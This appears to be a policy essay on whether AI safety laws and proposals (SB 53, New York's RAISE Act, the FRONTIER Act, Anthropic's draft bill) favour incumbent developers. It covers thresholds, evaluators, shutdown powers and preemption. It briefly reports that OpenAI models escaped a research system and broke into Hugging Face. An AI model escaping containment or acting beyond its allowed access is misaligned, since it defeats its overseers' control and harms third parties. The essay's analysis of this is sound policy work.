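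Frontier developers below $500 million in annual revenue must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and leave whistleblowers free to speak. Large ones must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments, disclose how far they used outside evaluators, and regularly tell the state about risks from models they use internally. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law.

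New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. Amendments signed in March 2026, which take effect on 1 January 2027, replaced these tests with California's two thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The change helped well-funded laboratories with few sales, as well as companies that distil other people's models.

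The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is somewhat stricter than California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large ones face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must also file a statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs before it operates a frontier model in the state. The fee clause requires "pro rata shares" but gives no formula. Equal shares, unlike shares based on revenue, would burden the smallest of the large developers most.

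Legislators made similar choices with California's SB 53. According to an Assembly committee analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, in both cases to answer opponents. The higher threshold helped mid-sized companies. Dropping the audits saved the largest developers money but meant less business for independent evaluators.

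Neither threshold perfectly identifies small companies. A laboratory with billions from investors and almost no customers gets the lighter duties, but a start-up that Google controls does not, because Google's revenue counts. Training with 10²⁶ operations becomes cheaper as chips improve, so more companies will cross that threshold unless legislators raise it. SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year.

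### What happened to competition under the GDPR

Economists have measured how another costly digital rule, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), affected competition after enforcement began in May 2018. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (Yun, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and concluded that the regulation modestly improved privacy but reduced start-up activity, increased market concentration and imposed disproportionate costs on smaller firms.

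Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used during 2018. Their software visited each site as if from France. One week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15%. Concentration among suppliers had risen by 17%, because sites tended to keep the biggest ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. By the end of the year both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall, but advertising suppliers were still 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so the rebound may partly reflect weak enforcement. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found higher concentration and a larger share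 for Google.

The effect on apps looks larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. More than a third of the available apps left when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new entry fell by 47.2%. The fall in entry matters more, because many of the apps that left may have had few users. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. But the law applied to nearly every app with European users, so the researchers had no good comparison group. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had built.

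Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, compared EU companies with similar American ones and estimated that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22% but total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because most companies spend relatively little on data. *Regulation has made EU firms less data-hungry*, in Computing, reports that large companies that relied more on computing than on data had smaller cost increases. By contrast, Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that the GDPR made the social media market less concentrated between 2015 and 2020, though the effect later faded.

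The app results are of little use for predicting the effects of SB 53, because the GDPR applies to anyone who processes EU residents' personal data, including a single app developer, while SB 53 puts most of its duties on a handful of very large companies. The results would be more relevant to a testing or licensing law with no exemption. The websites' behaviour may be a better guide to AI. The websites faced legal risk and kept their biggest suppliers, and a bank that was legally responsible for the safety of the AI model it used might likewise choose the best-known developer. That would help incumbents even if start-ups had no compliance costs.

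### Who gains from five kinds of rule

| Rule | Likely to gain | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing before release | Developers with models already on sale | Quick decisions, or licences only for the most capable models |
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Developers that already publish them | An exemption for small companies |
| Outside evaluation | Independent evaluators, and developers with high revenue | Public funding, or lighter tests for less capable models |
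| Liability for harm | Companies with little to lose in court | Compulsory insurance, which would also benefit insurers |
| Limits on open-weight models | Developers that sell access to closed models | Limits only on models with proven dangerous abilities |

Licensing probably has the greatest potential to protect incumbents, because a challenger can't sell anything while it waits for a licence. An incumbent also has to wait to release its next model, but it can keep selling its current one. New York's filing requirement resembles a licence because a large developer can't operate without filing, but the developer only has to provide information and pay a fee, not show that its model is safe.

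Publication rules cost the leading companies little. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, and its findings state that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore raises costs most for large companies that had not published one.

Outside evaluation would add little to the cost of developing a frontier model. A new version now costs billions of dollars to train, and a $5 million test would add only 0.5% to a $1 billion project. A delay of several months would probably hurt a challenger more than the fee. The usual objection that only rich companies could afford outside evaluation, which the Washington Examiner made, is therefore weak for companies that train frontier models. It has more force for a small company that adapts an existing model cheaply, if the law requires a new test each time.

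Liability rules don't require companies to get a permit or pay in advance. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for one technology tend to entrench incumbents, and that courts can handle AI with the general law on compensation for harm. Start-ups would benefit, partly because they could escape paying the full amount for serious harm. A company with $20 million in assets can lose at most $20 million, however much damage it does, while Anthropic could lose billions. Compulsory insurance would make the small company take the risk more seriously, but it would also bring back an upfront cost.

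Limits on open-weight models are the clearest case of a safety rule that would benefit particular companies. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone could download, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. A ban on such models would protect American companies that sell access to closed ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions, and that Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never sought a ban. He acknowledged that one would shield American companies from competition but said this had never been his goal, according to news.baeke.info (2026).

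A law can limit open-weight models without naming them. A closed model might pass a safety test because its developer filters dangerous requests and closes suspicious accounts. An equally capable open-weight model might fail the same test because people who download it can remove its safeguards. Failing the open-weight model is reasonable if its abilities could help someone make a biological weapon, but otherwise the test would mostly protect the closed model's sales.

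### The argument that safety rules concentrate power

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published by the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues that rules on developing models would concentrate power even if regulators were honest. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer, will never be used for harm. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore let the public use only a restricted service, while people inside the company keep the full model and extend their lead by using it to build better ones. Anyone who wants to catch up would need permission from a licensing board, which companies would have a strong incentive to capture. Howard would instead regulate dangerous uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and hold people liable for harm.

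Howard's argument is strong against licensing and bans on open-weight models, but it barely applies to SB 53, which doesn't restrict anyone's access to a model. A later incident also weakens one of his premises, that developing a model can't be harmful because models do harm only when someone uses them. In July 2026, according to Kahn, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed research system and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Rules on how customers use AI would not have prevented that.

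In July 2026 the computer scientist Andy Konwinski made a related argument about private companies in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a few companies now decide, in the name of safety, who may work with the best models. He calls this a "permissioned frontier". His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski wants a publicly and philanthropically funded research centre with enough computing power to offer an alternative.

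The policy Konwinski describes would have raised rivals' costs without any law, so it falls outside Yandle's theory. He also attributes much of the concentration to the cost of training and the scarcity of computing power. Rejecting every safety law would not change either cause, or the companies' power to decide who gets access.

### Whether Anthropic's proposals favour smaller companies

In an August 2026 post on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. His examples were SB 53, the stricter California bill SB 1047, tougher tests for the most capable models, and a slower pace for those models alone.

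SB 53 supports only part of this. Amodei wrote that the law completely exempts companies below its revenue threshold, but those that train frontier models still have to publish basic information and report incidents. The law also does little to slow anyone, since it does not make developers wait before releasing a model and its maximum fine for a violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. A law that burdens companies so little gives small ones little advantage, but it is also poor evidence for Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture.

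The proposal to slow only the most capable models would help challengers more, because they could catch up. It might also save the leaders money. Salop and Scheffman listed research races among the ways that companies raise one another's costs, and a limit on all the leaders would let them spend less on racing each other. Whether the leaders gained overall would depend on how quickly the challengers caught up.

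Mandatory testing is the hardest proposal to judge, and it matters most because it could keep a model off the market. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei called for binding rules like those for aircraft. As quoted in an online discussion, he proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Because the threshold doesn't depend on revenue, a company with few sales could face the same test as Anthropic.

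In August Amodei said the tests should be lighter for models behind the frontier. That would help a challenger while it was behind, but the challenger would face the full test just as it became a serious competitor. A fixed computing threshold would also cover more companies each year, unlike one that moved with the best models. For mandatory testing to favour smaller companies, as he intends, the law would need a moving threshold, quick decisions, and a test that an open-weight model without dangerous abilities could pass.

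## Reading the text of a bill for provisions that favour incumbents

Yandle's point that bootleggers care about a rule's details applies to AI bills too. A person can support AI safety without having an opinion on who pays the evaluators or how long a shutdown order lasts, but a company may gain or lose more from those clauses than from the bill's general aim. Six questions cover most of the places where an AI safety bill could favour an incumbent.

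| Question | What an incumbent would want | Wording that would prevent the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the law cover? | Full duties for challengers much smaller than itself | Duties that increase in steps with spending and revenue |
| Who sets the standards, and who can change them? | Standards copied from its own practices, or weak ones that nobody can tighten | Public rulemaking, with regular review and power to tighten as well as relax |
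| Who picks and pays the evaluators? | A free choice among evaluators that need its business | Government licences, and a regulator that assigns the evaluator |
| Who must prove danger or safety? | A heavy burden on the government for models already on sale, and on the developer for new ones | The same burden for every developer, with quick review by a court |
| Which other laws does it override? | All state laws on the subject, in exchange for modest federal duties | Preemption only where the federal duty is at least as strict |
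| How does it treat existing products? | An exemption for models already on sale | The same duties for old and new models after the same grace period |

A clause that matches the middle column shows who would benefit, but not who asked for it or why. A grace period for existing models, for example, may exist only because nobody could test them all in a month.

### Two proposals for a federal law

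Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It grew out of a much broader discussion draft released in June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that draft ran to 269 pages, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The July bill is 74 pages long and deals only with frontier AI. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with cosponsors from both parties.

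The other proposal came from Anthropic, which had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress. Politico published it on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the company confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals it had promoted since June. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that on 7 December Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his staff had gone beyond their intended task, and that he had not read it. He described the draft as something short of a formal bill.

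### Coverage and existing products

The FRONTIER Act has three levels of duty. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A *large* developer is one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It must also publish a safety framework, follow it, pay for a yearly audit and register with the government. A *very large* developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. It must also hire a licensed evaluator to assess its precautions continuously.

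These steps put the heaviest duties on the incumbents. According to a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, tying coverage to spending spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. The spending test also catches many, but not all, of the well-funded laboratories with few customers that California's revenue test misses. Because a developer has to meet both conditions, a laboratory that spent $20 billion over three years and earned $40 million would stay at the lowest level, however capable its model.

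The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the department could not bring that model under the law. This restriction mostly helps challengers. Raising the top threshold above an incumbent's revenue could help that incumbent, but the bill directs officials to keep covering developers whose work presents catastrophic risk.

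Two timing rules favour companies that are already large. Models already on sale need no new report until the developer substantially modifies them. Companies that qualify as large when the bill becomes law get a year to publish a framework and arrange an audit, while a company that qualifies two years later gets 90 days. The shorter deadline is probably a minor burden, because a growing company can anticipate when it will reach the threshold. Giving every company the same period would remove that burden.

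Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft exempts existing models from a shutdown. The Act covers a model's development, release and internal use, and the draft would let the government block a model's use as well as its release.

### Standards and evaluators

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The Under Secretary would also license evaluators, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it would test developers' precautions. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

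Under the evaluators' standard, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This part of the standard could favour the biggest companies. Suppose two very large developers have equally capable models, one with 500 million users and the other with 50 million. The more popular model might offer ten times the benefit, so its developer could justify accepting more risk. More users also create more opportunities for misuse, but the danger that a model escapes its developer's control may not grow in proportion to the number of users. A fixed limit on risk would remove this advantage, though it might also keep very useful models off the market.

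Anthropic's draft bill has no licensing requirement. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

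The draft forbids payments that depend on an evaluation's result, but a developer could still choose a different evaluator next time. An evaluator with four equally valuable clients could lose a quarter of its income by giving one of them an unfavourable result.

Self-certification would make evaluations cheaper for every developer, but the fee matters less to Anthropic than to a small competitor. Anthropic would gain more from avoiding delay than from the lower fee, since an evaluator that wants to keep its client is less likely to hold up a release.

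Hashim also thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules for security at AI companies and its treatment of containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic would have little reason to include these duties if it only wanted to save itself trouble. But the duties could still help Anthropic commercially if it already met them and its competitors did not.

### Who has to prove that a model is dangerous

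Both proposals treat a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act requires the harm to come from a single incident, so the risk of a model helping with a hundred separate attacks, each killing ten people, might not count as catastrophic.

The proposals differ more on which causes of harm count. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's draft lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion and theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. If a model stole $2 billion by impersonating company executives, the FRONTIER Act would probably apply, but Anthropic's draft might not unless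 the theft involved a cyberattack or an escape.

They differ most on how the government can stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce acts first and defends the decision later:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but not if the danger is too urgent.
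2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to reach a decision. The Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most, unless a final order replaces it. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding of danger.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. The court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

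Anyone who breaks an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation can lead to ten years in prison.

Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry." According to Hashim, Calvin objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use, and thought the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than under existing law.

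The draft's emergency procedure would let a court issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the developer, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considers this inadequate. He wants the government to stop the model first and argue afterwards, because mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible.

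A judge can grant a temporary restraining order quickly, so the delay may be short when the evidence is clear. Having to persuade a judge matters more when the evidence is uncertain, as it might well be before the first disaster of a new kind. The department might also have little evidence of its own. Mowshowitz points out that the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be an evaluator the developer chose.

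### Two readings of the court clause

The court clause could be Anthropic's way of protecting its business. Its revenue is $65 billion a year, so a 45-day halt to all its sales would cost about $8 billion. An order against one model would cost less, but it could still send customers to competitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported in June that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it another reason to avoid a sudden shutdown. Mowshowitz takes potential abuse seriously but thinks the clause looks like a decision to put business first.

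It could also protect against a government that misuses its power. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist the company as a supply-chain risk. The Trump administration also sent Anthropic an export-control directive in 2026, and the company took its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone in response. Even Mowshowitz calls that shutdown terribly ad hoc and says it damaged relations with American allies.

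The FRONTIER Act partly supports this worry. Courts cannot review a provisional order unless a final order follows, except on constitutional claims. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could therefore stop its best model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. The bill offers some protection by requiring the Secretary to notify Congress within three days and barring another provisional order on the same facts. No other official, including the President, could use a different procedure to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

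Distrust of the federal government explains why Anthropic would want a judge involved early. It may also explain the lack of licensing, since an administration could license only evaluators it liked. But it does not explain two other features of the draft, which commercial self-protection explains better. According to Hashim, the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. And a judge would have to consider the downsides of blocking a model but not the downsides of failing to block it.

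A drafter worried only about abuse could have let the Secretary stop a model immediately and required a judge's approval within three days. That would have protected the public during an emergency and limited the damage from a malicious order. We can conclude from the text, at most, that fear of abuse was a good reason for some court review, but not for this version.

### Preemption and the value of a weak rule

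The court clause would protect OpenAI, Google and any new developer as much as Anthropic, so it is hard to see how it would raise rivals' costs. Its commercial value depends on what other governments could do, which both proposals limit through preemption.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to make disclosures about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the Act targets. The Illinois law requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers.

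However, the bill's preemption clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while its duties apply only to developers that pass the 10²⁶ threshold. States could not impose new duties in those three areas on companies below the threshold, even though the act itself imposes none on them. Since the department cannot lower the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to close the gap. The gap helps small developers more than incumbents. Limiting preemption to the developers the act regulates would prevent it.

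Anthropic's draft overrides similar state laws but offers less in return. Federal officials could not tighten its standards for evaluators or models, so stronger rules would depend on Congress. Hashim criticises this rigidity and quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent AI auditing. Purser argued that a law that preempts many state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

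The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June. Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that the company had asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk. Amodei also wrote that month that developers of frontier models should have to meet "high standards of safety" before release, Axios reported. The draft contains no procedure for officials to set such standards.

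A company could profit from a federal safety law that preempts state laws, even if its competitors lose nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company sees a 25% chance that some state will pass a law costing it $2 billion in delayed releases. A federal law that prevents this is worth $500 million to the company on average. If complying with the federal law costs $50 million, the company comes out $450 million ahead.

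An analyst should look for mild provisions as well as strict ones. Yandle's bootlegger gains from a strict rule because it closes the bars, but an AI company may gain more from a mild rule that prevents strict ones. Federal preemption can cancel duties that states already impose and forbid future ones, leaving the company better off than if Congress had done nothing.

Safety advocates would still matter to such a coalition because their support would make the federal law look like a serious response to the danger. Once the law passed, Congress might be reluctant to return to the subject. Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft could prevent stronger regulation just as public concern about AI had made it possible.

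Preemption can also serve the public by replacing conflicting rules with a better one. In the same press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Democratic cosponsor Scott Peters praised the FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork." The commercial benefit becomes suspicious when the federal duties are much weaker than the state duties they replace or would prevent. By that test, the FRONTIER Act requires considerably more of the largest developers in exchange for preemption than Anthropic's draft does.

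### The backlash and Anthropic's reply

The draft's most prominent critics included people who normally want the same kinds of laws as Anthropic. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" but now on the defensive. The reaction is evidence against the theory that safety advocates simply follow Anthropic. Yandle thought bootleggers could rely on Baptists to report other people's violations, but here the safety advocates, in the Baptist role, were scrutinising Anthropic, their supposed ally.

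Some critics came from outside the safety movement. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) objected that Anthropic was trying to write its own laws, and rejected the other AI companies' proposals too. This objection would apply even to a strict draft. But companies often suggest legislative language, and legislators can reject it. The danger is greater when legislators lack the expertise to notice what a clause does.

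Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced at length. He said that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted. His replies on the main points were:

- **Preemption.** It should be narrow and come only with a very strong federal standard. Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.
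- **Blocking a model.** Courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power is open to abuse, but the standard should not be so high that the government can never use the power. The draft would leave other national-security powers and export controls in place.
- **The threshold for harm.** The figures came from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.

Mowshowitz welcomed the change on preemption but still found the position unacceptable. A draft sent to Congress is usually an opening offer, and he worried that a weak one showed how little Anthropic would settle for. He agreed that the thresholds had always been a compromise between safety advocates and industry, but thought events such as the break-in at Hugging Face had strengthened the case for lowering them.

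The revision will be a useful test of the bootlegger explanation. If Anthropic restores the states' powers, accepts licensed evaluators and still campaigns for the bill, the clauses that favoured it were probably not the reason for its support, but they probably were if it loses interest once they are gone. Amodei has continued to ask Congress for regulation, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that his proposals had met with little enthusiasm outside the company.

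### Private evaluators and the problem of choice

Both bills rely on private evaluators. Some opponents of regulation, including the R Street Institute, would give private organisations an even larger role. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models.

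The case for private governance is that specialists know more than officials and can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for using the industry's expertise while having the Commerce Department set licensing criteria and intervene only in an emergency. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, likes the combination of competing evaluators and licences the government can revoke.

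These arguments partly answer the worry about capture. If officials do not write detailed technical rules, companies have fewer opportunities to influence those rules, and outdated methods are easier to replace. But a developer that can choose its evaluator has another way to get a favourable result. Only a handful of companies are likely to reach the FRONTIER Act's highest level, so each would be a very important client. Like officials, evaluators would depend on developers for information, but they would also depend on them for income.

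Competition could make this better or worse, depending on whether customers, insurers and the public can tell which evaluators are careful. The FRONTIER Act makes quality easier to judge by requiring developers to publish redacted reports. Evaluators must also send each full report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes to a finished report before officials see it. The department can order another assessment to check the findings.

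But the bill also protects evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Someone who was seriously injured, or the family of someone who died, could sue only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might risk evaluating frontier models without some protection, but this much leaves a careless evaluator with little to lose except its reputation and its licence, and it might lose those only after the disaster.

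Ball's proposal creates a different incentive, because the certificate itself would protect the developer from lawsuits. Companies with large assets to lose, usually incumbents, would benefit most from this protection and so have the strongest reason to look for a lenient certifier. Government oversight could limit this, but officials would again need enough expertise to recognise a bad evaluation.

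Taking the choice of evaluator away from developers would deal with the problem more directly. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the government could assign licensed evaluators at random and replace them every few years. Evaluators would have less incentive to please developers, though also less incentive to improve their methods to win clients. Random assignment would also make it harder for a hostile administration to send a hostile evaluator to a particular company. Developers would have to show their secrets to organisations they had not chosen, so the system would need strict confidentiality rules. The FRONTIER Act already provides for licensing and confidentiality, so a fairly small amendment could add such a system. Anthropic's draft would need a licensing system first, because random assignment is of little use if any organisation can certify itself and join the pool.

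## Comparing what AI companies say with how they lobby

If AI safety rules protect incumbents, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic expect to profit from them, the companies should call for such rules and keep supporting them after legislators have drafted them. Their response to drafted rules is better evidence than their praise for regulation in general, which they can offer without giving anything up.

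The record could fit any of three versions of the theory. In the version closest to Yandle's, incumbents want strict rules, such as licensing, that hold back their rivals. In the second, they want weak rules that require little beyond what the companies already do and make stricter rules less likely. In the third, they support regulation in general but oppose every bill that would bind them.

### Positions on six laws and proposals

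| Measure | In favour | Against, or seeking a weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice for complying with it | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft lobbied to narrow it; Meta refused to sign the code |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or EU rules to count instead; Andreessen Horowitz criticised it |
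| New York's RAISE Act | OpenAI and Anthropic, once the governor had negotiated changes | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Federal bans on state AI laws (2025 proposals) | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Still in committee in September 2026 | Anthropic circulated a weaker draft of its own |

SB 1047 was the strictest of the state bills, and it divided the companies most clearly. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Some of the opposition was qualified. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, a legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless the bill changed and Meta as having "concerns". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This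 AI Bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft each sent lawmakers a lengthy letter.

An appendix to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) wrongly lists OpenAI among SB 1047's supporters. In a letter to the bill's author on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) said it joined other AI labs in opposing the bill. The mistake matters because it would raise the number of supporters among the leading developers from one to two, and make the bill look much more like an incumbents' project.

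OpenAI and Anthropic came late to supporting New York's RAISE Act. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of $10 million to $30 million, according to *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025). The two companies welcomed the law that December, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

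OpenAI and Google asked the White House in March 2025 to override state AI laws. In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Most of the largest developers therefore worked to remove state rules, which is hard to explain if they expected those rules to protect them from competition.

### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

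Sam Altman called for a licensing agency in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. This is the best evidence that an incumbent wanted strict rules. He also proposed safety standards with tests for dangerous abilities, and audits by independent experts. He said the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source developers. Fortune (2024) reports that many people were suspicious of the request, fearing that regulation would benefit a few developers at the expense of competition.

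OpenAI had already been lobbying in Brussels for lighter rules, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in June 2023. He used documents that the magazine had obtained from the European Commission under freedom-of-information rules. In September 2022, OpenAI had sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though customers might use it in high-risk ways. The high-risk label would have required transparency, traceability and human oversight. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest requirements should apply to companies that use AI for risky purposes, not to those that build general-purpose models.

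The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave developers of general-purpose models a shorter list of duties instead of treating the models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI had wanted this outcome, but other companies had too, so the documents do not establish how much OpenAI's paper contributed. In May, Altman had said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the law, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

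The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. GPT-3 was a weak model by 2023, and someone could believe that it needed few rules while far more powerful models needed a licence. But both positions suited OpenAI. The European position moved compliance costs from the developer to its customers, many of them smaller companies, while a licence would have made it harder for competitors to catch up. Smaller developers also had powerful allies. Chun and colleagues note that President Macron of France openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, a French competitor of OpenAI.

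OpenAI's later conduct is harder to reconcile with the testimony. SB 1047 included safety standards and outside audits for models more powerful than any that then existed, much as Altman had proposed, but OpenAI opposed it, saying such rules should be federal. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman at another hearing about a European-style system of prior government approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous", although the licensing he had earlier asked for is a form of prior approval. He may have changed his mind honestly, since the political climate and the competition with China had both changed, but a company that saw licensing as protection from rivals would have had good reason to keep asking for it.

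### SB 1047 from introduction to veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A California Assembly committee's analysis put the computing threshold at about ten times what any existing model had used. The bill barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk*.

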